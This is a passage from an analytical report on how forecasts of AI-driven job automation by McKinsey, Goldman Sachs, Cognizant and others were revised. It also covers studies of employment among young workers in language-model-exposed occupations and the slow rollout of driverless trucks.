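where each *t* is the year in which machines reach the required level of one ability. Suppose that marking essays requires language understanding, expected in 2027, and the recall of facts, which machines already have. Moving language to 2023 makes the activity automatable four years earlier. Cleaning a hotel room might require language too, for reading a guest's note, but if it also requires dexterity that machines will lack until 2040, the revision changes nothing.

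McKinsey estimates that activities requiring natural-language understanding take up 25 percent of all working time, and for many of them, that understanding was almost the only capability machines still lacked. Its estimate of the potential to automate managing and developing people rose from 16 percent in 2017 to 49 percent in 2023, and its estimate for applying expertise rose by 34 points. The estimates for physical work changed much less, and those for collecting and processing data, which earlier software already did well, also rose only a little.

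These rises are not independent findings, because they rest largely on one reassessment. If McKinsey's experts overestimated machines' ability with language in 2023, they also overestimated how much of management and expertise could be automated. The 49 percent is a share of activities within management, such as writing an evaluation or planning a schedule, not a share of managers.

### From technical potential to adoption

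McKinsey also forecasts when companies will automate work in practice. Its model adds time after a capability exists for someone to build a usable product, for the product to become cheaper than the worker, and for its use to spread. McKinsey expects later adoption in countries such as India and Mexico, where lower wages mean the product takes longer to become the cheaper option.

In McKinsey's 2017 scenarios, half of working time was automated between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint around 2053. The 2023 scenarios moved that range to between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. McKinsey calls this an acceleration of roughly a decade, though the midpoint moved eight years earlier, the start of the range five years and the end ten.

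The wait until the midpoint fell by 14 years, from 36 years in 2017 to 22 years in 2023. Six of those years had passed between the two forecasts, and the other eight came from predicting an earlier date. The forecasts also had slightly different targets. The first was for automating half of the work people did in 2016, and the second was for automating half of the work they did in 2023. Work that companies automated in between no longer counts, so the later target is somewhat harder to reach.

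Neither range has been tested, and they overlap so much that most outcomes would fit both. If companies reach the halfway mark in 2050, for example, both editions would be right. McKinsey also narrowed the gap between its early and late scenarios for technical capability, and describes this as greater confidence. That is hard to justify, because its experts had just seen language understanding arrive before their earliest date, and such a miss is normally a reason to widen a range.

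### Why 57 percent is not a downgrade

McKinsey's 2023 estimate of 60 to 70 percent covered the world, while the 57 percent that Yee and colleagues published in November 2025 covers only the United States, so the lower figure doesn't establish that McKinsey revised its estimate down. Countries differ in how many people farm, sew clothes or work in offices, so the two figures would differ even if McKinsey's view of what machines can do had stayed the same. A direct comparison would require a US figure for 2023 or a global one for 2025.

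McKinsey's latest model again uses a different measure. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that automation could reduce US labor demand by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs by 2035, while growth elsewhere could add demand for more than 40 million. They expect roughly 11 million workers, or 7 percent of employees, to need a new occupation, with a range of 6 million to 16 million.

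Those percentages imply a workforce of about 157 million, so 36 million jobs would be about 23 percent of it. This share is much lower than 57 percent because it allows for slow adoption and because Ramírez and colleagues assume that automating an hour of work does not remove an hour of employment. It also measures something different from the 2045 midpoint, which concerns hours of work worldwide. These figures don't show whether McKinsey became more or less optimistic about adoption between 2023 and 2026.

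The 2035 forecast's estimate of 36 million lost jobs is better supported than its estimate of 40 million new ones. The lost jobs are drawn from work that people do today, which researchers can at least list. The new jobs include some in health care and construction, which are reasonable to expect given an aging population and old infrastructure, but also jobs created by AI that Ramírez and colleagues say nobody can yet imagine. The forecast net gain is about 4 million jobs, which is probably smaller than the uncertainty in either total.

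### Goldman Sachs and the constant 15 percent

Goldman Sachs has changed its estimate of how many jobs AI will displace, but not its view of AI. Briggs and Kodnani (2023) published the bank's first estimate in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, four months after ChatGPT's release. They calculated that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7 percent. They also estimated that it could automate 18 percent of work worldwide and replace 7 percent of US jobs, according to RTTNews' *Generative AI Could Impact 300 Mln Jobs* (2023). The 300 million in that headline is the number of full-time jobs the economists considered exposed to automation, far more than they expected to be lost.

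Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) gave almost the same estimate as the previous one. It put displacement at 6 to 7 percent of US workers if companies adopt AI widely, and at 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, who made the estimate, expected AI to raise labor productivity by about 15 percent once companies had fully adopted it. The bank kept the 6 to 7 percent estimate in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and in March, when Fortune (2026) equated it with roughly 11 million jobs.

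In June 2026 the figure rose to about 9 percent, or 15 million workers over ten years. In a Goldman Sachs podcast, Briggs explained that it came from combining two numbers:

*D* = *g* × *s*

Here *D* is the share of workers displaced, *g* is the gain in productivity from AI, and *s* is the share of workers that a 1 percent gain in productivity has displaced in the past. Since *g* was still 15 percent, the whole increase in *D* had to come from *s*. The old estimate of 6 to 7 percent implies an *s* between 0.40 and 0.47, while the new one implies 0.6.

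PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) gives the bank's reason, which it takes from a report by the financial site Seeking Alpha. The earlier method looked at the stock of unemployed workers, and the new one looks at the flow of workers out of their jobs. The two can differ a great deal. If 1,200 people lose their jobs over a year and each needs three months to find another, only about 300 are unemployed at any one time:

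1,200 × 3/12 = 300

Unemployment counts exclude people who have stopped looking for work. A count of departures from jobs includes both them and the unemployed, so it is higher for the same events.

Briggs published the details in a research note in October. Zhao Ying (2026), in *5年消失25%岗位*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that each 1 percent of productivity growth from technology has temporarily raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. The effect on departures from jobs was larger, at 0.5 to 0.6 points, and hiring fell by about 0.2 points. Multiplied by 15, these figures become

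15 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent and 15 × 0.6 = 9 percent displaced

15 × 0.2 = 3 percent lower employment from slower hiring

The 9 percent figure is the top of a range that starts at 7.5 percent, barely above the old estimate. Briggs wrote "up to 9%" in October, but many headlines left out "up to."

The new method is better suited to the question, because a person who loses a job and finds another after a month has still been displaced. But it counts departures, so a worker who loses two jobs to automation in ten years may be counted twice. It also takes *s* from earlier technologies, such as those that replaced typists and telephone operators. The formula assumes that AI will displace as many people for each unit of productivity as those technologies did, and that a gain of 15 percent will displace fifteen times as many people as a gain of 1 percent.

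The bank's assumptions about AI itself are all in *g*, which stayed at 15 percent in every version from August 2025 to October 2026, while models improved quickly. Its estimate of the share of work that AI could automate also changed little. Briggs and Dong used 25 percent of US work hours in January 2026, and an earlier Goldman Sachs forecast by Briggs and Kodnani used about 25 percent of tasks in advanced economies. Both figures describe full adoption many years ahead, so the bank may have allowed for better models from the start. If so, progress since 2023 was no reason to change them. Otherwise, the estimates are out of date, and raising *g* to 20 percent would raise displacement to 12 percent.

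### What the 15 million would experience

Briggs expects the economy to create enough new jobs for the workers AI displaces, although PYMNTS's headline says that AI will eliminate 15 million jobs. The US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. Displacing 15 million workers evenly over ten years would add 1.5 million to the annual losses, or about 5 percent. Briggs therefore expects the unemployment rate to rise by less than one percentage point in any year.

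In June, Briggs described workers as both "reallocated" and displaced, using the two words within a minute of each other. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an account of the October note, suggests that Briggs's language had hardened from the first word to the second by October, but the wording of the forecast changed less than the coverage of it did.

The formula estimates only how many people leave their jobs. The more comforting prediction, that they will find others, is extrapolated from the past 80 years, when new kinds of work accounted for about 85 percent of job growth by Goldman's estimate. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a guest on the same podcast, objected that no law of economics guarantees that new jobs will match the old ones. Acemoglu nevertheless expected net losses of less than 2 to 4 percent over the next five years, because most companies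 still lack reliable and easy-to-use AI products. This estimate is compatible with Briggs's 9 percent, which counts lost jobs without subtracting new ones as Acemoglu does.

McKinsey's estimate of 11 million and Goldman's of 15 million also measure different things, though both cover about a decade in the United States. McKinsey counts workers who change occupation, while Goldman counts workers who lose their positions. Someone who loses a job in a bank's call center and finds one in an airline's call center would be in Goldman's total but not McKinsey's, so Goldman's total should be higher even if the two agreed about everything else.

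### Layoffs that wait for a recession

The October note also contained a forecast about timing. Briggs found that companies have mostly automated jobs away during downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, then fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. When unemployment was already rising, a 1 percent productivity gain from technology raised the jobless rate by an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

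Briggs also studied 25 occupations that technology had hit hard, including proofreaders, meter readers and travel agents. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25 percent within five years, and employment of photo processors fell by nearly 60 percent. For every extra percentage point of national unemployment, employment in the 25 occupations fell by about another 4 percent. Zhao notes that these occupations are closer to a worst case than a typical one. Briggs chose them because technology had damaged them, so the 25 percent figure doesn't measure how often such damage occurs.

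The pattern gives the bank an explanation for the lack of mass layoffs so far. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in November that Goldman considered the wave delayed and expected another year of little hiring and few layoffs. Goldman's economists had made the same argument in October 2025, before 2026 passed without mass layoffs. Under this argument, quiet years don't count against the forecast, but the bank will have been wrong if jobs exposed to AI shrink no faster than others in the next recession.

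### Cognizant's 2032 forecast

Cognizant, an information technology company that sells AI services to businesses, made the sharpest revision. In 2023, it and the research firm Oxford Economics forecast that generative AI would affect 90 percent of US jobs to some degree by 2032. In a January 2026 update, Cognizant said the share was already 93 percent and average exposure was about 30 percent higher than it had forecast for 2032.

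Cognizant sells help with AI, so it benefits from telling clients that they have six years less than they thought. The claim may still be true, and other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. But the share of jobs affected "to some degree" is a poor measure of change, because it includes occupations in which AI helps with only one task in twenty, and because it was already at 90 percent and could hardly rise further. The average exposure is more informative, though it depends on Cognizant's own ratings of what AI can do.

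### Capability, method and scope

The table lists the main revisions. "Capability" means the forecaster judged that machines could do more, or could do it sooner. "Method" means the forecaster calculated the same quantity in a new way, and "scope" means the later figure covers different workers or a different effect.

| Forecaster and quantity | Earlier | Later | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAB: employees in jobs with over 70 percent of tasks replaceable | 15 percent (2013) | 25, 34 and 38 percent (2016, 2019 and 2022) | Capability |
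| McKinsey: earliest date for median human language understanding | 2027 (2017 report) | 2023 (2023 report) | Capability |
| McKinsey: potential to automate managing and developing people | 16 percent (2017) | 49 percent (2023) | Capability |
| McKinsey: potential to automate all work time, worldwide | 50 percent (2017) | 60 to 70 percent (2023) | Capability |
| McKinsey: midpoint for automating half of work time | 2053 (2017 report) | 2045 (2023 report) | Capability |
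| McKinsey: potential to automate all work time | 60 to 70 percent, world (2023) | 57 percent, US (2025) | Scope |
| McKinsey: effect on US work | 57 percent of hours automatable (2025) | Labor demand cut by 36 million jobs by 2035 (2026) | Scope |
| Goldman Sachs: US workers displaced | 6 to 7 percent (2025) | Up to 9 percent (2026) | Method |
| Cognizant: US jobs affected to some degree | 90 percent by 2032 (2023) | 93 percent already (2026) | Capability, by its own account |

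Every revision attributed to capability in the table went toward more automation or an earlier date. Statistical tests are needed to tell whether a careful forecaster could have predicted that direction. The rows are less independent than they look, because generative AI prompted the four McKinsey revisions of 2023, Cognizant's revision and the last step in the German series. The earlier German steps are more independent, since the IAB had added 19 points by 2019, when few people outside the field had heard of language models.

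### Kai-Fu Lee's 50 percent

Individuals revise their forecasts too, usually without publishing a method. In 2017 Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google's business in China, predicted that AI would replace half of all jobs within ten years. In a television interview in early 2019, he gave a lower estimate of about 40 percent within 15 years. After language models spread, he returned to the higher number, and in 2024 he defended his original forecast of 50 percent by 2027 as accurate.

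Lee spoke of AI replacing or displacing jobs, which most listeners would take to mean that people would lose their jobs. In that sense, his forecast is about to fail, since the US unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact*. If he meant what machines could do, his forecast is close to McKinsey's 57 percent and may well be right.

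Briggs wrote in an October 2026 note that fear of imminent job losses had cooled since peaking in the spring, and Zhao reports that announcements of AI-related layoffs had fallen well below their high. Briggs still confirmed, in the same note, the highest displacement estimate that Goldman had published as its main forecast.

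## 2022 to 2026: employment in jobs exposed to language models

Goldman Sachs's displacement forecast covers ten years, but if language models are already replacing workers, employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 should have grown more slowly in occupations with high exposure scores than in those with low scores. Economists in several countries have looked for this difference. Most have found little or none among workers as a whole, but several have found one among workers in their early twenties.

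### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

Exposed occupations may have been growing faster or slower than others for years, so comparing growth only since 2022 can mislead. Many researchers therefore measure how much the difference in growth changed:

*D* = (*h*₁ − *h*₀) − (*l*₁ − *l*₀)

Here *h* is employment growth in high-exposure occupations and *l* is growth in low-exposure ones, with 0 for the period before ChatGPT and 1 for the period after. Economists call *D* a difference in differences. Suppose employment in exposed occupations grew by 8 percent in the three years before ChatGPT and 3 percent in the three years after, while employment in the others grew by 5 percent both times:

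*D* = (3 − 8) − (5 − 5) = −5 percentage points

*D* is the effect of AI only if nothing else changed the growth of exposed occupations relative to the rest. Many exposed occupations are office jobs that did unusually well during the pandemic. If the 8 percent came from that boom and these occupations normally grow by 3 percent, their growth has returned to normal, and *D* would be −5 even without language models. US interest rates also began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and higher rates discourage hiring. Employers who had learned to manage staff remotely could move office work abroad or prefer experienced people who need less supervision.

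### Young workers in US payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths using the exposure scores GPT-4 had produced for Eloundou and colleagues.

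They found no widespread job loss. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The figures for workers aged 22 to 25 are very different. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed occupations is lower by

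1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19 percent

Only about half of the 19 percent shortfall reflects a fall in employment in exposed jobs, and the rest reflects growth in less exposed jobs. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms fell by 1.9 percent. Employment grew in every older age group, and none of those groups showed a comparable gap between exposed and other occupations.

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Pay barely differed between the two groups, although the records cover only base salary, not bonuses, commissions or shares, which matter most in the highly paid jobs that tend to be exposed.

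### Automating and complementing uses

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to separate two ways of using AI. They counted handing a task over to Claude as automation, and working on it with Claude as complementing the worker.

For 22-to-25-year-olds, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automating use. Complementing use had no clear relationship with their employment. Among workers aged 41 to 49, growth was 2.4 points higher for each additional standard deviation of complementing use and had no clear link to automating use. Results were similar in newer Claude records.

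This split is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates have no obvious connection with how people use a chatbot. But the split could also arise if people hand over whole tasks most often in routine clerical work, which was shrinking long before ChatGPT. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same split in a government survey. They found a split in the same direction, but the estimate was imprecise and depended on how they treated earlier trends.

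Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models reproduce textbook knowledge better than knowledge gained through experience, which Polanyi described as knowing more than we can tell. Beginners have mostly textbook knowledge. To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model rate how much each of 7,514 job titles relies on each kind of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on textbook knowledge, but these occupations also employ many graduates, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant after controlling for this.

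### Testing the other explanations

They also tested several other explanations by adjusting the comparison between the most and least exposed fifths. These estimates use data from firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Growth in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
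| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain very little of the gap. The measure of sensitivity to rates is based on changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss some effects on office work. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they allowed for working from home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same equation on the ADP records, the link to AI remained and the link to remote work disappeared. One of the two datasets must be misleading, and neither team has shown which. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs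 that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work and offshoring are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, cutting the gap roughly in half. If the share of graduates in an occupation also indicates how well language models do its work, this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the unadjusted gap includes the effect of that poorer preparation as well as any effect of AI. The effects of education and AI are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. The 8 points that remain after all three adjustments could be due to chance.

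The end of the pandemic boom explains only part of the decline. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and relative employment then fell to about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

These figures also show that the relative decline was no faster after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It was 13 points in the roughly two and a half years before the release and 17 points in the three and a half years after. Frank and Javadian Sabet likewise found that exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate earlier. Something kept the decline going after the boom had unwound, but that cause need not have begun with ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they are not estimates of what AI caused.

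### From 13 to 16 to 19 percent

The study's main estimate of the employment shortfall has risen with each major version, from 13 percent with data to July 2025, to 16 percent in the November 2025 version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025), to 19 percent with data to June 2026. The first two figures allow for shocks to each firm and the third does not, so part of the rise comes from the change in method. By the newer method, the shortfall was already 15 percent in July 2025 and grew by four points in the next eleven months.

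Meanwhile, some of the estimates that allow for shocks to each firm became weaker. These estimates are meant to rule out troubles at particular firms as the explanation. In one of them, the decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from about 11 percent in the first version to about 5 percent in the latest, which is no longer statistically significant. The decline for the next most exposed fifth stayed at 10 to 12 percent. Between versions, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added newer data, improved how they match job titles to exposure scores, and filled in missing occupation codes. The simple gap largely remained after these changes.

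The gap is also larger at ADP's clients than in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment at these firms grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2 points. The results are similar for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points at ADP's clients and 21 in the survey. They differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers gaining ground in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey account for part of the difference. The 19 percent figure is therefore probably too high for the whole economy, though the decline in white-collar industries is not limited to ADP's clients.

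A Census Bureau study by Tucker used government records that cover employers of all sizes. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, report that the study found a 12.4 percent decline for workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries, and that Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline to interest rates.

### The same gap after earlier recessions

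Meng and Chen studied young workers by applying today's exposure scores to earlier years. They used government records from 21 states to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, in exposed industries and in others. The table shows how employment changed between 2022 and the end of 2025.

| | Exposed industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 24 | −13 percent | +9 percent |
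| Ages 35 to 44 | +2 percent | +7 percent |

Young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by 20 percent relative to other industries, and older workers' by 5 percent. Comparing the two isolates what happened to the young in particular:

1 − 0.80 / 0.95 = 16 percent

Meng and Chen then made the same calculation for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and the years that followed. The relative declines were about 15 and 18 percent, even though language models were not yet available to employers. Young people depend more on new hiring than older workers do, so their employment falls more when employers in these industries stop recruiting. A gap between young and older workers therefore does not by itself show that AI is the cause.

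In the earlier declines, exposed industries shed older workers too, but this time older workers' employment seems to have held up. The recent decline also came without a recession and was larger than in most periods without one. Something unusual has probably happened to young workers in these industries, but the evidence is not overwhelming. When Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, they got a result this extreme about 12 percent of the time. In a separate household survey, the relative decline was 12 percent by one method of adding up the data and 2 percent by another.

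### Australia and Europe

*AI and employment in Australia* (2026), by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), covers workers of all ages. It reports that employment grew by 5.6 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5 percent in the least exposed fifth. The most exposed fifth includes many clerical jobs that were already in long-term decline, so DEWR also estimated how growth had changed, using quarterly data on 355 occupations going back to 2015.

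Before ChatGPT, exposure was not significantly related to employment growth in this model. By February 2026, an occupation with exposure one standard deviation above average had about 2 percent fewer workers than its earlier trend implied. The effect was clearer in recent quarters than in 2023, which is consistent with firms taking time to adopt AI.

The 2 percent effect is not robust. DEWR found a significant effect with only one of the three exposure scores it tried, and that effect was no longer significant when it excluded the pandemic years. Job advertisements did not show the same pattern, even though firms that need fewer people might be expected to advertise less. DEWR calls the finding a reason to keep watching, which seems right.

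In Australia, employment of people aged 20 to 24 grew slightly faster than employment of people over 25, and graduate unemployment stayed low. But these figures cover all young workers, and the US gap appears only when young workers in exposed jobs are counted separately. DEWR cites a working paper based on Australian administrative records that found some signs of lower hiring of young people in exposed occupations.

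German and French results are similar. In *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?*, Ketheeswaran (2026) reports no general fall in German employment from AI, but a small and growing negative effect among younger people. In France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI*. Fewer contracts have also ended, so French firms, like ADP's clients, seem to be recruiting less without dismissing more.

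Humlum and Vestergaard tested the role of AI in Denmark more directly than exposure scores alone allow, by comparing workplaces that encouraged staff to use it with workplaces that did not. In 2025 they reported no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that employment has also declined among young Danes in exposed jobs, but that the decline was not concentrated in the workplaces that encouraged AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that adoption is not the main driver of the decline.

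This is probably the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline among young workers, at least in Denmark. It isn't decisive, because employers may stop recruiting juniors if they expect to use AI later, and staff may use chatbots without their employer's encouragement. French firms that report heavy use of AI also have about the same total employment as other firms. US evidence is more mixed. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior hiring slowed at firms that adopted AI, while another study linked Copilot use to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

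### How much depends on the score

In the ADP data, the choice of exposure score made little difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives, including the 2018 score for machine learning and the score based on Copilot conversations. With each one, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent. In Australia, however, changing the score made the effect statistically insignificant.

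The difference may come from the size of the effect. Nearly every exposure score ranks office jobs near the top and manual jobs near the bottom, so a large gap between young workers in the two groups will appear with almost any score. An effect of 2 percent across all ages is small enough that the details of the ranking matter.

Yin and Ogut's estimates of the effect of exposure on employment are small and sensitive to how exposure is measured. Using survey records of US workers from 2015 to 2024, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest Claude data and by 0.22 points with the latest. When they reweighted the Claude data to match the US workforce, the effect shrank by 93 percent and could not be distinguished from zero. The effect measured with Copilot data shrank by 42 percent but remained statistically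 significant. None of these estimates amounts to mass displacement, and they leave open whether there is any effect.

### What a finding of no effect can rule out

Several US studies have found no clear effect. The Budget Lab at Yale found no "discernible disruption" in the broader labor market, and Chandar, an economist who worked on the ADP study, found no significant decline in employment in exposed occupations in a government household survey. In a March 2026 study, Anthropic found a small negative effect only among young workers. Meng and Chen repeated Anthropic's comparison of unemployment rates and found that the rate had risen 0.2 percentage points more in exposed occupations than elsewhere, with an uncertainty range of −0.15 to +0.58.

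Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined recent graduates' unemployment from June to August 2026, when many look for their first job. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure showed no significant increase either. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that offer more remote work.

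These surveys cover far fewer people than a payroll company's records, so they can easily miss a modest effect. In their study of null results, Meng and Chen calculated how large an effect could go undetected. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI. They reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, which works out to about 0.36 hours saved per hour of use.

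If employers turned all of that saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.36 percent for every 1 percent of working time that people spend with AI. Meng and Chen reanalyzed the Budget Lab's comparison and could rule out only falls larger than 0.39 percent on the same measure. The survey data are therefore compatible with no job losses, and also with employers having cut jobs in proportion to all the time AI saved.

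The calculation assumes that time spent with AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score and that employers everywhere respond in the same way. No one has confirmed either assumption, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If AI saves about 2 percent of working hours, turning all of that saving into job cuts would eliminate only about 2 percent of jobs. Surveys that find no effect on employment are evidence against claims that AI has already eliminated a large share of work, but they can't rule out losses this small.

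### If firms wait for a recession

Briggs argues that firms automate jobs away mainly in downturns. A firm with plenty of orders has little reason to dismiss trained people and reorganize their work, but when orders fall it has to cut costs anyway, and the jobs that software can do are an obvious place to start. If this is right, the years since 2022 are a poor test, because the United States has had no recession since ChatGPT appeared.

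The argument applies better to layoffs than to hiring. Suppose a firm has 100 clerks, 10 of whom leave each year, and buys software that does the work of 20. If it stops replacing those who leave, it reaches 80 clerks in two years without dismissing anyone. A recession might speed this up but isn't necessary. The fall in hiring of young people in the United States and France fits this slower process, so even years without a recession can provide some evidence. There may also be some layoffs, since a study of unemployment claims in California found suggestive signs of higher rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

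Briggs's own estimates also suggest that the lack of a recession can explain only part of why unemployment has not risen more. The extra unemployment they show in downturns is smaller than the average effect of the same productivity gain, so a good part of the effect should appear without a downturn. Slow adoption is an equally good explanation, given how few working hours people spend using AI.

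Young workers in exposed industries fell behind by 15 to 18 percent during and after the last two long downturns, in 2001 and 2008, when language models played no part. A similar decline in the next recession would therefore not be evidence that AI was responsible. To suggest an effect of AI, the decline would have to be clearly larger than in those downturns, or larger at firms that use AI than at similar firms that do not. Whether the jobs return afterward also matters, and it could take years of recovery to find out.

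## Three occupations: truck drivers, radiologists and programmers

It is easier to see why a forecast failed in a single occupation than in totals across occupations, because researchers can check what the workers do, what machines can do and how many people have the job. Forecasters made confident predictions about truck drivers, radiologists and programmers, and these went wrong in different ways.

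### Truck drivers

Levy and Murnane's 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*, contains the example of a driver turning left against oncoming traffic. The driver has to take in cars, traffic lights, storefronts, trees and perhaps a police officer, and judge which of them matter. Levy and Murnane thought it was enormously difficult to put this knowledge into software, except for highly structured situations.

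This was an accurate description of 2004. In March of that year, the best vehicle in a US military agency's desert race for driverless vehicles covered less than eight miles of a 142-mile course. But in October 2010, Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles, some of them in city traffic. Frey and Osborne cited both events in 2013 to show how quickly machines could enter nonroutine work, and gave heavy truck drivers a score of 0.79.

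Google's cars still had a trained operator behind the wheel, so they had not yet saved anyone's labor. Many people later overlooked this difference between automating driving and saving labor. In October 2016 a truck built by Otto, an Uber subsidiary, carried beer for 120 miles along a Colorado highway while its driver sat in the sleeping berth. Two months later, a White House report estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter between 2.2 and 3.1 million US jobs, including at least 80 percent of heavy truck drivers' jobs. The report gave no date and predicted that the change would take years or decades, but the beer delivery made it easy to imagine that the losses were close.

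Most of the companies that were supposed to make trucks driverless failed or gave up. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, lists Starsky Robotics and Locomation, which shut down, TuSimple, which left the United States, and Waymo and Uber, which abandoned their truck programs. A loaded truck at highway speed takes a long way to stop, so its software has to recognize hazards much earlier than it would on city streets, and a mistake is more likely to kill someone. Engineers had expected highways to be easier than city streets, as they are for people.

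Truck drivers also do work other than driving. If a truck breaks down, the law requires someone to put warning devices on the road behind it, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. Drivers secure cargo, inspect the trailer before and after each trip, and report mechanical problems, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*. Some also load and unload the truck.

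### Driverless freight in 2026

The self-driving truck company Aurora planned to launch its commercial service by the end of 2024 (Aurora, 2022). It began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, four months late. Trucking Dive reported that by late 2025 Aurora had five driverless trucks and had covered more than 100,000 miles. For part of that time, a person sat in the driver's seat without driving, at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

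Aurora's driverless trucks had covered more than half a million miles in total by September 2026, according to Mogg (2026), in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*. Someone who drives 40 hours a week at an average of 50 miles an hour covers about 100,000 miles a year, so the trucks' total equals only about five years of one person's driving.

Aurora is now growing quickly. It expected to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of the year, and expected its manufacturing partner to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October (Aurora, 2026). It reported no collisions that it attributed to its software. Its competitor Kodiak had 35 customer-owned trucks by June 2026, some of which carry freight in the Texas oil fields with nobody on board. Kodiak still used a safety observer on the highway between Dallas and Houston. At the beginning of December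 it was only nearing its first driverless highway service, according to *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026).

Federal rules limit a driver to 60 hours in seven days, while a driverless truck could in principle run for all 168. One truck can therefore replace at most

168 / 60 = 2.8 drivers

At that rate, 200 trucks could do the work of 560 people, or about one in 4,000 of the 2.2 million heavy truck drivers in the United States. Even 1,000 new trucks a year would replace at most 2,800 drivers annually. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 237,600 openings for truck drivers each year, many because drivers retire or change occupation, so companies could add trucks at this pace for a long time without dismissing anyone.

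Driver employment has grown. Land Line's *Employment growth in trucking expected to slow down* gives official counts of 1.96 million jobs in 2018 and 2.03 million in 2019, and by 2024 there were 2.24 million. The Bureau projects another 4 percent growth by 2034. This growth does not show that drivers' jobs are safe from automation, because almost no trucking has been automated yet. Forecasters who expected automation soon after 2016 underestimated how long the technology would take to mature and how long companies would then need to build and sell it. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 did better, giving automation a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2027.

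### Radiologists

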